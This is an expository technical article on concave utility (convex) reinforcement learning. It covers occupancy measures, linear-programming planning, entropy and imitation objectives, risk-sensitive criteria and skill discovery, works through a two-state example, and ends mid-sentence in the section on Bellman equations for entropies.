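# Concave objectives over state-action visitation: reward maximisation, entropy and imitation learning in one form

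## Visitation measures and the convex analysis they need

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. In the standard formulation, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Some goals are hard to express as fixed rewards for individual actions, such as having a robot spread its time evenly over a building or drive the way a particular person drives.

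One way to handle such goals is to summarise the agent's long-run behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a linear function of those frequencies, while evenness of coverage and closeness to a demonstrator are concave functions of them (roughly, functions that curve downwards). Researchers call the wider class of problems concave utility reinforcement learning, or convex reinforcement learning. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) maximises a concave function, and *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) minimises a convex one. The two names describe the same problem because a change of sign turns one form into the other.

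### Markov decision processes and return

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a starting distribution μ over states and, usually, a reward r(s,a) for each state-action pair. Both sets are finite here. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent observes the state s_t and takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1} drawn from P(·|s_t,a_t). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

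A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action. A stationary policy, π(a|s), depends only on the current state. More general policies may also depend on the time or on the full history.

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks the weight of a reward t steps ahead to γ^t. The expected return of a policy is

J(π) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ].

The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1. Many authors leave the factor out, including Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. The factor multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so it does not change which policy is best.

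### The occupancy measure and its flow constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy applies the same weighting to visits:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), with t counted from 0.

The entries of the visitation measure d are non-negative and sum to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as behaviour averaged over time with a geometric distribution. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, d(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s taking action a when it stops. Summing over actions gives the state marginal, d(s) = Σ_a d(s,a).

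(A warning for anyone checking formulas against the literature: Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, and Zahavy and colleagues print this sum starting from t = 1, in which case the entries add up to γ and not to 1. The constraints both papers go on to use are those of the t = 0 version.)

Not every table of non-negative numbers summing to 1 is an occupancy measure, because the agent cannot be in a state without having arrived there. To turn that into an equation, split the sum for d(s') into its first term and the rest. The first term is (1 − γ)μ(s'). For every later step, the probability of being in s' is the probability of each state-action pair one step earlier times the chance that it leads to s'. Pulling one factor of γ out of the remaining sum leaves

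Σ_a d(s',a) = (1 − γ) μ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) d(s,a), for every state s'.

*SPOT* (2025), a paper on tree-shaped policies, interprets the left side as the flow out of a state and the right side as the flow into it. Summing the equations over all states shows that total visitation is 1, so normalisation needs no separate constraint.

### A two-state example

An agent starts at A in an environment with two states, A and B. It has two actions, stay and switch, and both always work. Two numbers specify a stationary policy: p, the chance of switching at A, and q, the chance of staying at B.

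The process never starts at B, so the flow constraint there reads d(B) = γ[ p d(A) + q d(B) ]. Substituting d(A) = 1 − d(B) and solving gives

d(B) = γp / (1 − γq + γp).

With γ = 0.5, four policies produce the following occupancy measures.

| Policy | p, q | d(A,stay) | d(A,switch) | d(B,stay) | d(B,switch) | d(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0, any | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | 1, 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
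| Go to B and stay | 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

An agent that goes straight to B and never leaves still has d(B) = 0.5, because the first step, spent at A, carries half of the total weight.

### The occupancy polytope and the way back to a policy

The flow constraints are linear equations, and the non-negativity constraints are linear inequalities. Together they define a polytope, a bounded convex region with flat faces. The example has four unknowns and two equations, so the region is two-dimensional. It is a triangle whose corners are the first three rows of the table.

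Every occupancy measure lies in the polytope. For the converse, take any point d in it and define

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s).

The uniform row gives π(stay|B) = (1/8)/(1/4) = 0.5, as expected. The formula is undefined where d(s) = 0, but any policy works in those states because the agent never visits them. Zahavy and colleagues pick actions uniformly there, while *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), restating a theorem from Puterman's textbook on MDPs, leaves the policy arbitrary.

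The recovered policy π produces d. If P_π is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under π, the flow constraints become a linear system for the state marginal, and Hazan and colleagues give its solution as d = (1 − γ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹μ. The inverse exists whenever γ < 1, so the solution is unique. The original d and the occupancy measure of π both solve the system, so they are equal.

The derivation of the flow constraints assumes only that the environment is Markov, so it also holds for policies that depend on the whole history. The occupancy measure of such a policy lies in the same polytope, and the formula above converts it into a stationary policy with identical visit frequencies. Stationary policies therefore reach every achievable d, and restricting the search to them does not lower the best achievable value of any objective that is a function of d.

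Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate the conversion with a single state and two actions, one that loops back and one that ends the episode. Suppose a policy loops exactly once and then ends. At γ = 0.5, the unnormalised discounted visits are 1 for looping and 0.5 for ending, so the stationary equivalent loops with probability 2/3 each time. At γ = 0.9, it would loop with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so the equivalent policy depends on the discount. The two policies have exactly the same discounted visit frequencies, but the original always takes two actions, while the stationary policy produces episodes of random length.

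Laroche and colleagues believed that nobody had formally proved the equivalence before. That seems wrong for the discounted case, since *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a proof to Borkar in 1988. However, the theorem by Laroche and colleagues also covers problems without discounting, where they show that the equivalence can fail for some infinite visit counts.

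### Planning as a linear programme

The expected reward at step t is Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a). Putting this into the definition of return and exchanging the order of the sums gives

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) d(s,a) = ⟨r,d⟩,

the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure. Planning in a known MDP thus means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear programme. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces this formulation to Manne in 1960, with further work by d'Epenoux in 1963 and Denardo in 1970. It is still in everyday use: *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from the same flow constraints.

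A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner, and the corners here are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The proof that every deterministic policy gives a corner is short. Suppose its occupancy measure were the average of two other points in the polytope. Neither point could have a positive entry where the average has a zero, so both would correspond to policies that take the same single action in every visited state. The two points would therefore be the same.

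It follows that some deterministic policy is always optimal for a fixed reward. The survey cites a stronger result from Blackwell (1965), that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Finding an optimal corner by enumeration is still hard. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the number of deterministic policies as |A|^|S|, the number of actions raised to the number of states, which is more than a trillion for 4 actions and 20 states.

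Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. For planning, the dual has one unknown V(s) per state, the value of being in that state. It minimises (1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s') for every state-action pair. These inequalities encode Bellman's optimality equations, the basis of most reinforcement learning algorithms. In the two-state example, with a reward of 1 for each step at B and γ = 0.5, the solution is V(B) = 2 and V(A) = 1. The dual optimum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the largest d(B) in the table.

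### Return is not concave in the policy

A function F is concave if, for any two points x and y and any weight w between 0 and 1,

F(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ wF(x) + (1 − w)F(y).

The value of a concave function at an average of points is at least the average of its values at those points. For F(x) = −x² and the points 0 and 1, the value at the midpoint is −0.25, while the average of the two values is −0.5. A convex function satisfies the reverse inequality, and a linear function satisfies both with equality. Concavity matters for maximisation because any local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is also a global maximum.

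Return is linear in d, and therefore concave in d, but it is not concave in the policy. With the reward still 1 for being at B and p = 1, the return is 1/3 at q = 0 and 1/2 at q = 1, for a mean of about 0.417. The policy halfway between them, q = 0.5, has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.4. If return were concave in the policy, this value would be at least the mean.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the general statement with a different small MDP, in which the agent collects its reward only by choosing correctly twice in a row. A policy that chooses correctly with probability 3/4 each time succeeds with probability 9/16, and one that does so with probability 1/4 succeeds with probability 1/16. The policy halfway between them chooses correctly with probability 1/2 each time and succeeds with probability 1/4, which is below the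 mean of the other two success probabilities, 5/16.

The curvature comes from the map from policies to occupancy measures. Changing how the agent acts at B also changes how often it is at B, so the two effects multiply. The occupancy measure of the averaged policy, q = 0.5, lies on the straight line between the two original occupancy measures, but 40% of the way along it instead of halfway. Neural networks add further curvature. Milosevic and Scherf stress that in deep reinforcement learning the map from network parameters to occupancies is highly non-convex, whatever the objective.

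A mixture policy avoids this problem by mixing the occupancy measures directly. It draws one policy from a list at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. As Hazan and colleagues explain, its occupancy measure is the weighted average of its members' occupancy measures. Tossing a fair coin between "alternate" and "go to B and stay" gives d(B) = (1/3 + 1/2)/2 = 5/12, or about 0.417, the mean of the two policies' values.

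A stationary policy can also match the mixture, with q = 0.6 rather than 0.5. The recovery formula gives this value because the averaged measure has d(B,stay) = 1/4 and d(B) = 5/12. The staying policy spends more time at B than the alternating one does, so it has more influence on the mixture's actions there.

### Gradients, entropy, divergence and conjugates

The gradient of F at d, written ∇F(d), lists the rate at which F changes as each entry d(s,a) changes. It has one number for each state-action pair, exactly like a reward function, and for F(d) = ⟨r,d⟩ it is the reward r itself. A differentiable concave function never rises above its tangents:

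F(y) ≤ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩.

The gradient of F(x) = −x² at x = 0.5 is −1. The tangent at that point has the value −0.75 at x = 1, where F is −1.

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads its weight. For a distribution x it is H(x) = −Σ_i x_i log x_i, where log is the natural logarithm and 0 log 0 is taken as 0. It is concave, equals 0 when one outcome has all the weight, and reaches its maximum of log n when n outcomes are equally likely. The uniform policy in the example has the state marginal (0.75, 0.25), with entropy 0.562. "Go to B and stay" has the state marginal (0.5, 0.5), with entropy log 2, or 0.693, so it visits the two states more evenly than acting at random does.

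The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution x is from a distribution y: KL(x‖y) = Σ_i x_i log(x_i/y_i). It is convex in x, is 0 only when x and y are equal, and is infinite if x puts weight somewhere that y puts none. It is not symmetric. For x = (0.5, 0.5) and y = (0.75, 0.25), KL(x‖y) is 0.144 and KL(y‖x) is 0.131.

The Fenchel conjugate takes slightly more work. For a convex function f it is

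f∗(y) = max over x of [ ⟨x,y⟩ − f(x) ].

If y is a list of prices and f(x) is the cost of producing x, then f∗(y) is the maximum profit. For f(x) = x²/2 and y = 3, the maximum is at x = 3, where the profit is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Nachum and Dai (2020) tabulate other conjugates in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*. The conjugate of KL(x‖p), with x ranging over probability distributions, is the logarithm of the average of e^y under p. For p = (0.75, 0.25) and y = (0, 1), this is log(0.75 + 0.25e), or about 0.357.

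Conjugates are useful here because applying the operation twice returns the original function, provided that f is convex and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Writing a concave utility as F = −f, and r for −y, that fact becomes

F(d) = min over r of [ ⟨r,d⟩ + f∗(−r) ].

Each r on the right is a reward function, and each bracket is the expected return under r plus a term that does not depend on d. A concave utility is therefore the pointwise minimum of a family of affine functions of d. For F(x) = −x²/2 at x = 0.5, the minimising r is −0.5, and the bracket equals −0.25 + 0.125 = −0.125, which is F(0.5). The minimising r is also the gradient of F at that point, so it changes with the agent's behaviour.

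## The concave objective: definition, members and non-members

Every problem in the class has the same form. Take an MDP without a reward, let K be its occupancy polytope, and let F be a concave function. The task is to find

max F(d) subject to d ∈ K.

F depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure d, and the recovery formula turns the best d back into a policy. K is closed and bounded, so a continuous F has a maximum on it. Since K is convex and F is concave, the average of two optimal occupancy measures is also optimal. If F is strictly concave (the defining inequality is strict whenever the two points differ), the optimal d is unique. F may also take the value −∞, as minus the KL divergence to a demonstrator does when the agent visits a state-action pair that the demonstrator never visits.

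Many authors write the objective in a regularised form,

F(d) = ⟨r,d⟩ − R(d),

where R is a convex function called the regulariser. It can express a taste for randomness, a cost for leaving some reference behaviour or a price for breaking a rule. The form is no narrower than the original one, since any concave F fits it with r = 0 and R = −F. People use it because r usually comes with the task, while R is something the designer adds and can turn up or down. Belomestny and colleagues treat the entropy-regularised MDP this way: if every state has a positive starting probability, the problem becomes the maximisation of a strictly concave function under linear constraints.

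### Names

Optimising a nonlinear function of visit frequencies dates back to at least 1989, when *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* formulated nonlinear programmes over state-action frequencies, with a penalty for variability in the stream of rewards. The current literature starts with Hazan and colleagues, who in 2018 maximised what they called a concave reward functional of the state distribution. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, moved to the full state-action measure and spoke of "general utilities", although their F is concave throughout. Zahavy and colleagues introduced the term "convex MDP" in 2021. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) titled their paper *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, a name often shortened to CURL, and credited the abstraction to the Hazan and Zhang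 groups.

The word "general" has since widened in meaning. In *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022), it covers any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. The definition in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) does not require differentiability: a linear function gives the standard MDP, a convex function to be minimised gives the convex MDP, and other functions are allowed too. "Convex RL" is also used loosely. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) uses the name for functions that, according to a footnote, may be convex, concave or neither. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) does require concavity, but it uses fixed-length episodes, gives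 each step its own occupancy measure and concave function, and sums the values of these functions over the steps.

### Members

Each objective in the table is written as a function to maximise. Here d_E is the expert's occupancy measure, λ and β are positive weights, and φ(s,a) is a vector of features for the state-action pair (s,a).

| Objective | F(d) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | ⟨r,d⟩ | Standard reinforcement learning |
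| Reward plus policy entropy | ⟨r,d⟩ − λ Σ d(s,a) log[d(s,a)/d(s)] | Entropy-regularised learning |
| State entropy | −Σ d(s) log d(s) | Exploring states evenly |
| State-action entropy | −Σ d(s,a) log d(s,a) | Exploring states and actions evenly |
| Squared distance to an expert | −‖d − d_E‖² | Imitation learning |
| KL divergence to an expert | −KL(d‖d_E) | Imitation learning |
| Reward with a data penalty | ⟨r,d⟩ − λ KL(d‖d_data) | Learning from a fixed dataset |
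| Constraint penalty | ⟨r,d⟩ − β p(⟨c,d⟩ − C), p convex | Keeping the expected cost ⟨c,d⟩ below C |
| Several rewards | g(⟨r₁,d⟩, …, ⟨r_k,d⟩), g concave | Trading off goals |
| Feature coverage | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ | Exploring in feature space |

(Signs in the literature need care. Zhang and colleagues print the KL divergence to a demonstrator as the utility to maximise, and Çelikok and colleagues list d log d for exploration. Taken literally, the first would push the agent away from the demonstrator and the second would reward concentrating on a few pairs.)

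Most rows are concave because a concave function g of a linear function of d is concave in d, and because sums of concave functions are concave. The state marginal, the expected cost and the list of returns are all linear in d. With several rewards, for example, g can be the minimum of the returns, so the agent maximises the lowest one.

The feature coverage objective in the last row, which comes from Zhang and colleagues, is the smallest eigenvalue of the uncentred covariance matrix of the features under d. This eigenvalue is the minimum, over all vectors v of length 1, of Σ d(s,a)(v·φ(s,a))². For each fixed v, the sum is the expected return under the reward (v·φ(s,a))², so it is linear in d. The objective is therefore concave, because it is a minimum of linear functions. Under this objective, the agent maximises its coverage of the direction it covers least. If the features only indicate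 which state the agent is in, the eigenvalue equals the visit frequency of the least visited state.

A limit ⟨c,d⟩ ≤ C can also be imposed exactly by intersecting K with a half-space, which leaves a polytope. The penalty version instead uses a function p that grows as the cost approaches or passes the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest a logarithmic barrier, which goes to infinity at the limit. Zahavy and colleagues allow any constraints g_i(d) ≤ 0 with g_i convex. They attach a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 to each and work with F(d) − Σ μ_i g_i(d), which is still concave in d.

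### Why a fixed reward may not be enough

Not every concave F has an equivalent reward that standard algorithms could maximise instead. Zahavy and colleagues prove that there is an MDP and a concave F for which no reward r(s,a) has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as F. For any reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, because a linear function on K attains its maximum at a corner. So if no deterministic policy maximises F, no reward can have the same set of optima.

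State entropy in the two-state environment is such an F when γ = 0.9. With p the chance of switching at A and q the chance of staying at B, the earlier formula d(B) = γp/(1 − γq + γp) gives 0 for staying at A, 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 for alternating, and 0.9 for going to B and staying. State entropy is largest at d(B) = 0.5, which none of them reaches. Setting the formula equal to 0.5 gives γp + γq = 1, or

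p + q = 1/γ ≈ 1.11.

Every stationary policy on that line is optimal, for instance p = q = 0.556, or p = 1 with q = 0.111. These policies share a state marginal but differ in their actions. Geist and colleagues warn about this kind of non-uniqueness for objectives that depend only on the state marginal.

For any reward on the four state-action pairs, at least one of the three deterministic behaviours maximises the reward, and that behaviour does not maximise entropy. This result is slightly stronger than the lemma, because it shows that an agent that perfectly optimises any fixed reward may still have less than maximal entropy. The loss can be tiny, since alternating has an entropy of 0.6918, against a maximum of 0.6931.

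The lemma is also only an existence claim, so it need not hold in every MDP. At γ = 0.5 the optimality condition becomes p + q = 2, which only "go to B and stay" satisfies. A reward of 1 for being at B has the same unique optimum, so here a fixed reward can replace the entropy objective. Lin and colleagues observe more simply that a nonlinear F is not an expected sum of any fixed rewards. This is also true at γ = 0.5, but it does not settle whether a substitute reward exists, because two different functions can have the same maximisers.

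There is a true statement that sounds like the opposite of the lemma. Suppose F is differentiable and d\* maximises it. Moving a little from d\* towards any other d in K cannot increase F, so

⟨∇F(d\*), d − d\*⟩ ≤ 0 for every d in K.

If d\* maximises F, it also maximises expected return when the reward is the gradient ∇F(d\*). The converse holds too, because a concave function never rises above its tangent at d\*. Other visitation distributions may also maximise expected return for this reward.

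In the example, the gradient of state entropy is −log d(s) − 1 for both actions in state s. At d(A) = d(B) = 0.5 this equals −0.307 for all four state-action pairs. Under a constant reward every policy is optimal, including the one that stays at A for ever and has zero entropy. A standard algorithm given the correct gradient as its reward is therefore not guaranteed to return the policy that maximises entropy.

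Geist and colleagues interpret this as a very large crowd of identical agents, spread over the state-action pairs according to d, with each agent receiving the reward ∇F(d). With state entropy, the reward is higher in less crowded states. They prove that d maximises F exactly when no single agent could gain by changing its policy, which makes the problem a special case of a mean-field game, the mathematical model of such crowds. At the even split, a single agent neither gains nor loses by moving, so the reward keeps the crowd at the optimum only because it would change if the whole crowd moved.

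### Risk per step

Published lists of members are least reliable for risk-sensitive objectives. Whether such an objective belongs to the class depends on which quantity is supposed to have low risk. Çelikok and colleagues include a mean-variance objective and a tail-risk objective among their concave utilities, and Mutti and colleagues list risk-averse learning in their table. Zhang and colleagues are more careful and say that the class contains many, but not all, of the risk-sensitive, exploratory, constrained and imitative objectives they mention.

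Start with the variance of the reward at a single step, drawn at random from d. It is

Var = ⟨r²,d⟩ − ⟨r,d⟩²,

where r² means the reward of each pair squared. The first term is linear in d and the second is minus a square, so this variance is concave in d. An agent that wanted variable rewards would have an objective inside the class. An agent that wants steady rewards maximises ⟨r,d⟩ − λVar, which contains +λ⟨r,d⟩² and is convex.

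For example, let the reward be 1 at B and 0 at A, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 2, and write x for d(B). The objective is x − 2(x − x²) = 2x² − x. It is 0 for staying at A and 0.72 for going to B and staying there. Halfway between those two occupancy measures it is −0.045, well below the average of the two values, 0.36. Both policies are local maxima, because the reward is constant under the first and nearly constant under the second. Hill climbing from any policy with d(B) below 0.25 will end at the policy that stays at A.

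A convex function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, so there is always a deterministic optimum. The difficulty is finding the right corner, but a problem isn't necessarily hard just because its objective is not concave. This one is manageable because the objective depends on d only through two linear quantities, ⟨r,d⟩ and ⟨r²,d⟩. If the mean reward is fixed at m, minimising the variance means minimising ⟨r²,d⟩ subject to ⟨r,d⟩ = m, which is a linear programme. The full problem can then be solved by searching over m. *Mean-Variance Tradeoffs in an Undiscounted MDP* (1994) uses a linear programme with one extra constraint to trace the best combinations of high mean and low variance.

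Tail risk per step behaves the same way. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, applied to rewards, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply it to the reward at a step drawn from d, which gives

max over t of Σ d(s,a) [ t − (1/α) max(t − r(s,a), 0) ].

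For each t this is linear in d, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. With the reward at B and α = 0.5, the maximum equals max(0, 2x − 1), which stays at zero until the agent spends half its time at B and then rises. The formula also suggests a way to solve the problem, which Lee and colleagues build on. When t is fixed, the bracket is an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can maximise, so only t remains to search over.

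### Risk of a whole trajectory

However, people who worry about risk usually mean risk in the total reward of an entire run. That risk is not a function of d, since it is easy to construct two policies with the same d but different risk.

As before, γ = 0.9 and the reward at B is 1. One policy tosses a fair coin at the start, then either stays at A for ever or goes to B and stays there. Its normalised return is 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, and d(B) = 0.45. The recovery formula gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. This policy moves from A to B with probability 1/11 at each step and never leaves B. Both policies therefore have an expected return of 0.45.

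The returns are distributed differently. The worst half of the gambler's runs earn nothing, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. Under the stationary policy, a run eventually reaches B with probability 1, and the worst half of runs earn about 0.21 on average. The variance of the return is 0.203 for the gambler and 0.077 for the stationary policy. No function of d alone can distinguish these policies. This is because, as Hazan and colleagues note, policies that use the history can produce a richer set of trajectory distributions than stationary ones, even though both produce the same set of occupancy measures.

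*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) studies the variance of total reward over a finite horizon. It develops algorithms whose running time grows with the values of the numbers in the problem, not just with their number of digits. It also proves that the problem is strongly NP-complete for some restricted classes of policies, which makes even such algorithms unlikely for those classes.

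Santos and colleagues apply a risk measure to F itself, evaluated on the visit frequencies of a single run. Those frequencies are random, and d is their average. With this objective, stationary policies are no longer sufficient in general.

### Skill discovery

Another objective that often appears on lists of members is diversity. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is an algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a set of policies, called skills, without any task reward. The algorithm draws a skill z with probability p(z), runs it, and rewards it for visiting states from which an observer could guess which skill is running. The quantity it maximises is the mutual information between skill and state,

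I = Σ_z p(z) Σ_s d_z(s) [ log p(z|s) − log p(z) ],

where d_z is the state marginal of skill z and p(z|s) is the probability that the running skill is z, given that the agent is in s.

Zahavy and colleagues rewrite this with Bayes' rule. Let d̄(s) = Σ_k p(k)d_k(s) be the average of all the skills' state marginals. Then p(z|s) = p(z)d_z(s)/d̄(s), the prior p(z) cancels, and the bracket becomes log[d_z(s)/d̄(s)]. Therefore

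I = Σ_z p(z) KL(d_z‖d̄).

The mutual information I is the average KL divergence of the skills' marginals from their mean d̄. KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, and d̄ is linear in the marginals, so I is jointly convex in the marginals. DIAYN maximises I and is therefore outside the class.

Suppose instead that there are only two equally likely "skills", one being the learner and the other a fixed expert. The same formula now measures how far apart the learner and the expert are. Skill discovery maximises it to push skills apart, whereas minimising it trains the learner to imitate the expert. Zahavy and colleagues show that this is the objective of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Minimising a convex function is the same as maximising its negative, which is concave, so GAIL is a member.

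Both also use nearly the same reward. Zahavy and colleagues differentiate each divergence separately and obtain DIAYN's reward, log p(z|s) − log p(z), plus a term 1 − p(z|s) that they call a gradient correction. They argue that this correction has no effect when all skills are equally likely. If we instead differentiate the whole sum I, the corrections cancel for any prior and leave exactly DIAYN's reward times p(z).

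Swapping the skill labels shows that the mutual information I is not concave. In the two-state environment at γ = 0.9, let one skill stay at A and let the other go to B and stay. With equal priors, I = 0.526, and swapping the labels gives the same value. Averaging the two arrangements gives both skills the same state marginal, so I drops to 0, whereas a concave function would be at least 0.526 there. In practice, DIAYN also adds each skill's policy entropy, which is concave, but a small amount of it does not make the whole objective concave.

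### What remains without concavity

Zhang and colleagues point out that Bellman's equation and the usual value function already fail when F is concave but not linear. Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action) fails too. Concavity still guarantees that any local maximum of F over K is a global maximum, so it may be possible to provably reach the best policy. For finite-horizon problems whose transitions are linear in known features, Lin and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best utility grows roughly as 1/ε², up to an error that depends on the class of policies. Standard reinforcement learning has the same dependence on ε in that setting.

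The guarantee weakens outside the class. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) seeks policies that hold up against a worst-case choice of a second variable. Its algorithm converges to a global solution when the model is known, the states are few enough to tabulate and the problem has the right curvature. In general, it offers only a bound on stationarity, meaning that it ends near a point where small changes bring little improvement.

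Local methods can still improve a policy when F is not concave. For any differentiable F, the gradient reward ∇F(d) gives the direction of improvement at the current policy, so an algorithm can compute it, take a small step and compute it again. Zahavy and colleagues add that their game between a policy and a reward-setter gives an upper bound on the best achievable utility even without concavity. The utility of any policy found is a lower bound, so if the two bounds are close, the policy is nearly optimal.

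Milosevic and Scherf argue that deep reinforcement learning loses very little when the objective is not concave. Its algorithms are local anyway, because the map from network parameters to occupancies is so irregular, and they need only the gradient at the current policy. The illustration is a single small experiment on a 5×5 grid, which maximises the mutual information between two policies while keeping both near a reference behaviour, and gets close to the optimum. The argument seems right for large networks, where concave objectives have no global guarantee either. It is less convincing for small problems with exact gradients, where the variance penalty above can leave a learner stuck at A, while a concave objective would have no such trap in K.

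## Three entropies of behaviour

An agent can be random in its choice of actions, or it can spread its time evenly over the states. Neither guarantees the other. Three entropies of the occupancy measure describe the possibilities. With π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s), they are

- policy entropy, H_π(d) = −Σ d(s,a) log π(a|s)
- state entropy, H_S(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)
- joint entropy, H_SA(d) = −Σ d(s,a) log d(s,a).

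Since log d(s,a) = log d(s) + log π(a|s), joint entropy is exactly the sum of the other two. (Names vary. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, call policy entropy "conditional entropy" and joint entropy "relative entropy".)

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, each entropy has a different maximiser. As before, p is the chance of switching at A and q is the chance of staying at B.

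| Policy | p, q | d(B) | Policy entropy | State entropy | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.693** | 0.562 | 1.255 |
| Go to B and stay | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | **0.693** | 0.693 |
| Best for joint entropy | 0.603, 0.603 | 0.302 | 0.672 | 0.612 | **1.284** |

Policy entropy reaches its maximum of log 2 when the agent chooses uniformly everywhere, but it then spends only a quarter of its time at B. State entropy reaches the same maximum under a deterministic policy, whose policy entropy is zero. Maximising joint entropy gives a compromise between the two. Setting its derivatives to zero gives p = q, with odds x = p/(1 − p) that satisfy x³ = x + 2, so x is about 1.521.

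A bonus for policy entropy rewards an agent for acting unpredictably, whether or not it reaches new states. Hazan and colleagues designed their exploration algorithm to maximise state entropy instead.

### Why policy entropy is concave

Joint entropy and state entropy are concave by the earlier rule that a concave function of linear quantities is concave. It is harder to determine whether policy entropy is concave, because it is the difference H_SA − H_S, and a difference of concave functions need not be concave.

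*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced GAIL, proves concavity with the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers,

(u₁ + u₂) log[(u₁ + u₂)/(v₁ + v₂)] ≤ u₁ log(u₁/v₁) + u₂ log(u₂/v₂).

Take two occupancy measures x and y, a weight w and a single pair (s,a). Set u₁ = w x(s,a), v₁ = w x(s), u₂ = (1 − w) y(s,a) and v₂ = (1 − w) y(s). The left side is then the term d(s,a) log[d(s,a)/d(s)] at the averaged measure. On the right, the weights cancel inside the logarithms, which leaves the weighted average of the same term at x and at y. Summing over all pairs and changing the sign gives

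H_π(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ wH_π(x) + (1 − w)H_π(y).

For weights strictly between 0 and 1, equality requires the two policies to choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that both visit. Such policies start in the same states and act alike from there, so they have the same occupancy measure. Policy entropy is therefore strictly concave on the occupancy polytope K, and adding any positive multiple of it to a reward objective gives a unique optimal d.

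Neu and colleagues reach concavity by another route, which also leads to the algorithms below. The Bregman divergence of a convex function R measures how far R rises above one of its tangents:

D(d‖d′) = R(d) − R(d′) − ⟨∇R(d′), d − d′⟩.

For R = −H_π, the gap between R and its tangent at the visitation distribution of π′ is Σ_s d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π′(·|s)), the KL divergence between the two policies averaged over the states that π visits. This gap is never negative, so R never falls below its tangents and is therefore convex.

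Policy entropy is still not concave in the policy itself. Müller and Cayci (2024) point this out in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, but their worked example contains a slip. The function they differentiate is positive at the uniform policy, where the divergence should be zero.

The claim is still right, as a variant of the earlier MDP shows. The agent must again choose correctly twice in a row, but instead of a reward it then reaches a state where it picks one of two actions at random forever. A wrong choice leads to a state where it repeats a single action. With γ = 0.99 and a probability of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 of choosing correctly each time, the policy entropy is 0.049, 0.180 or 0.392 respectively. The middle value is below 0.221, the mean of the other two.

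### Which entropies allow a Bellman equation

A Bellman equation works out the value of a state from the rewards available there and the values of the states that follow. For a concave utility, the natural candidate for the reward is the gradient. The gradient of policy entropy is

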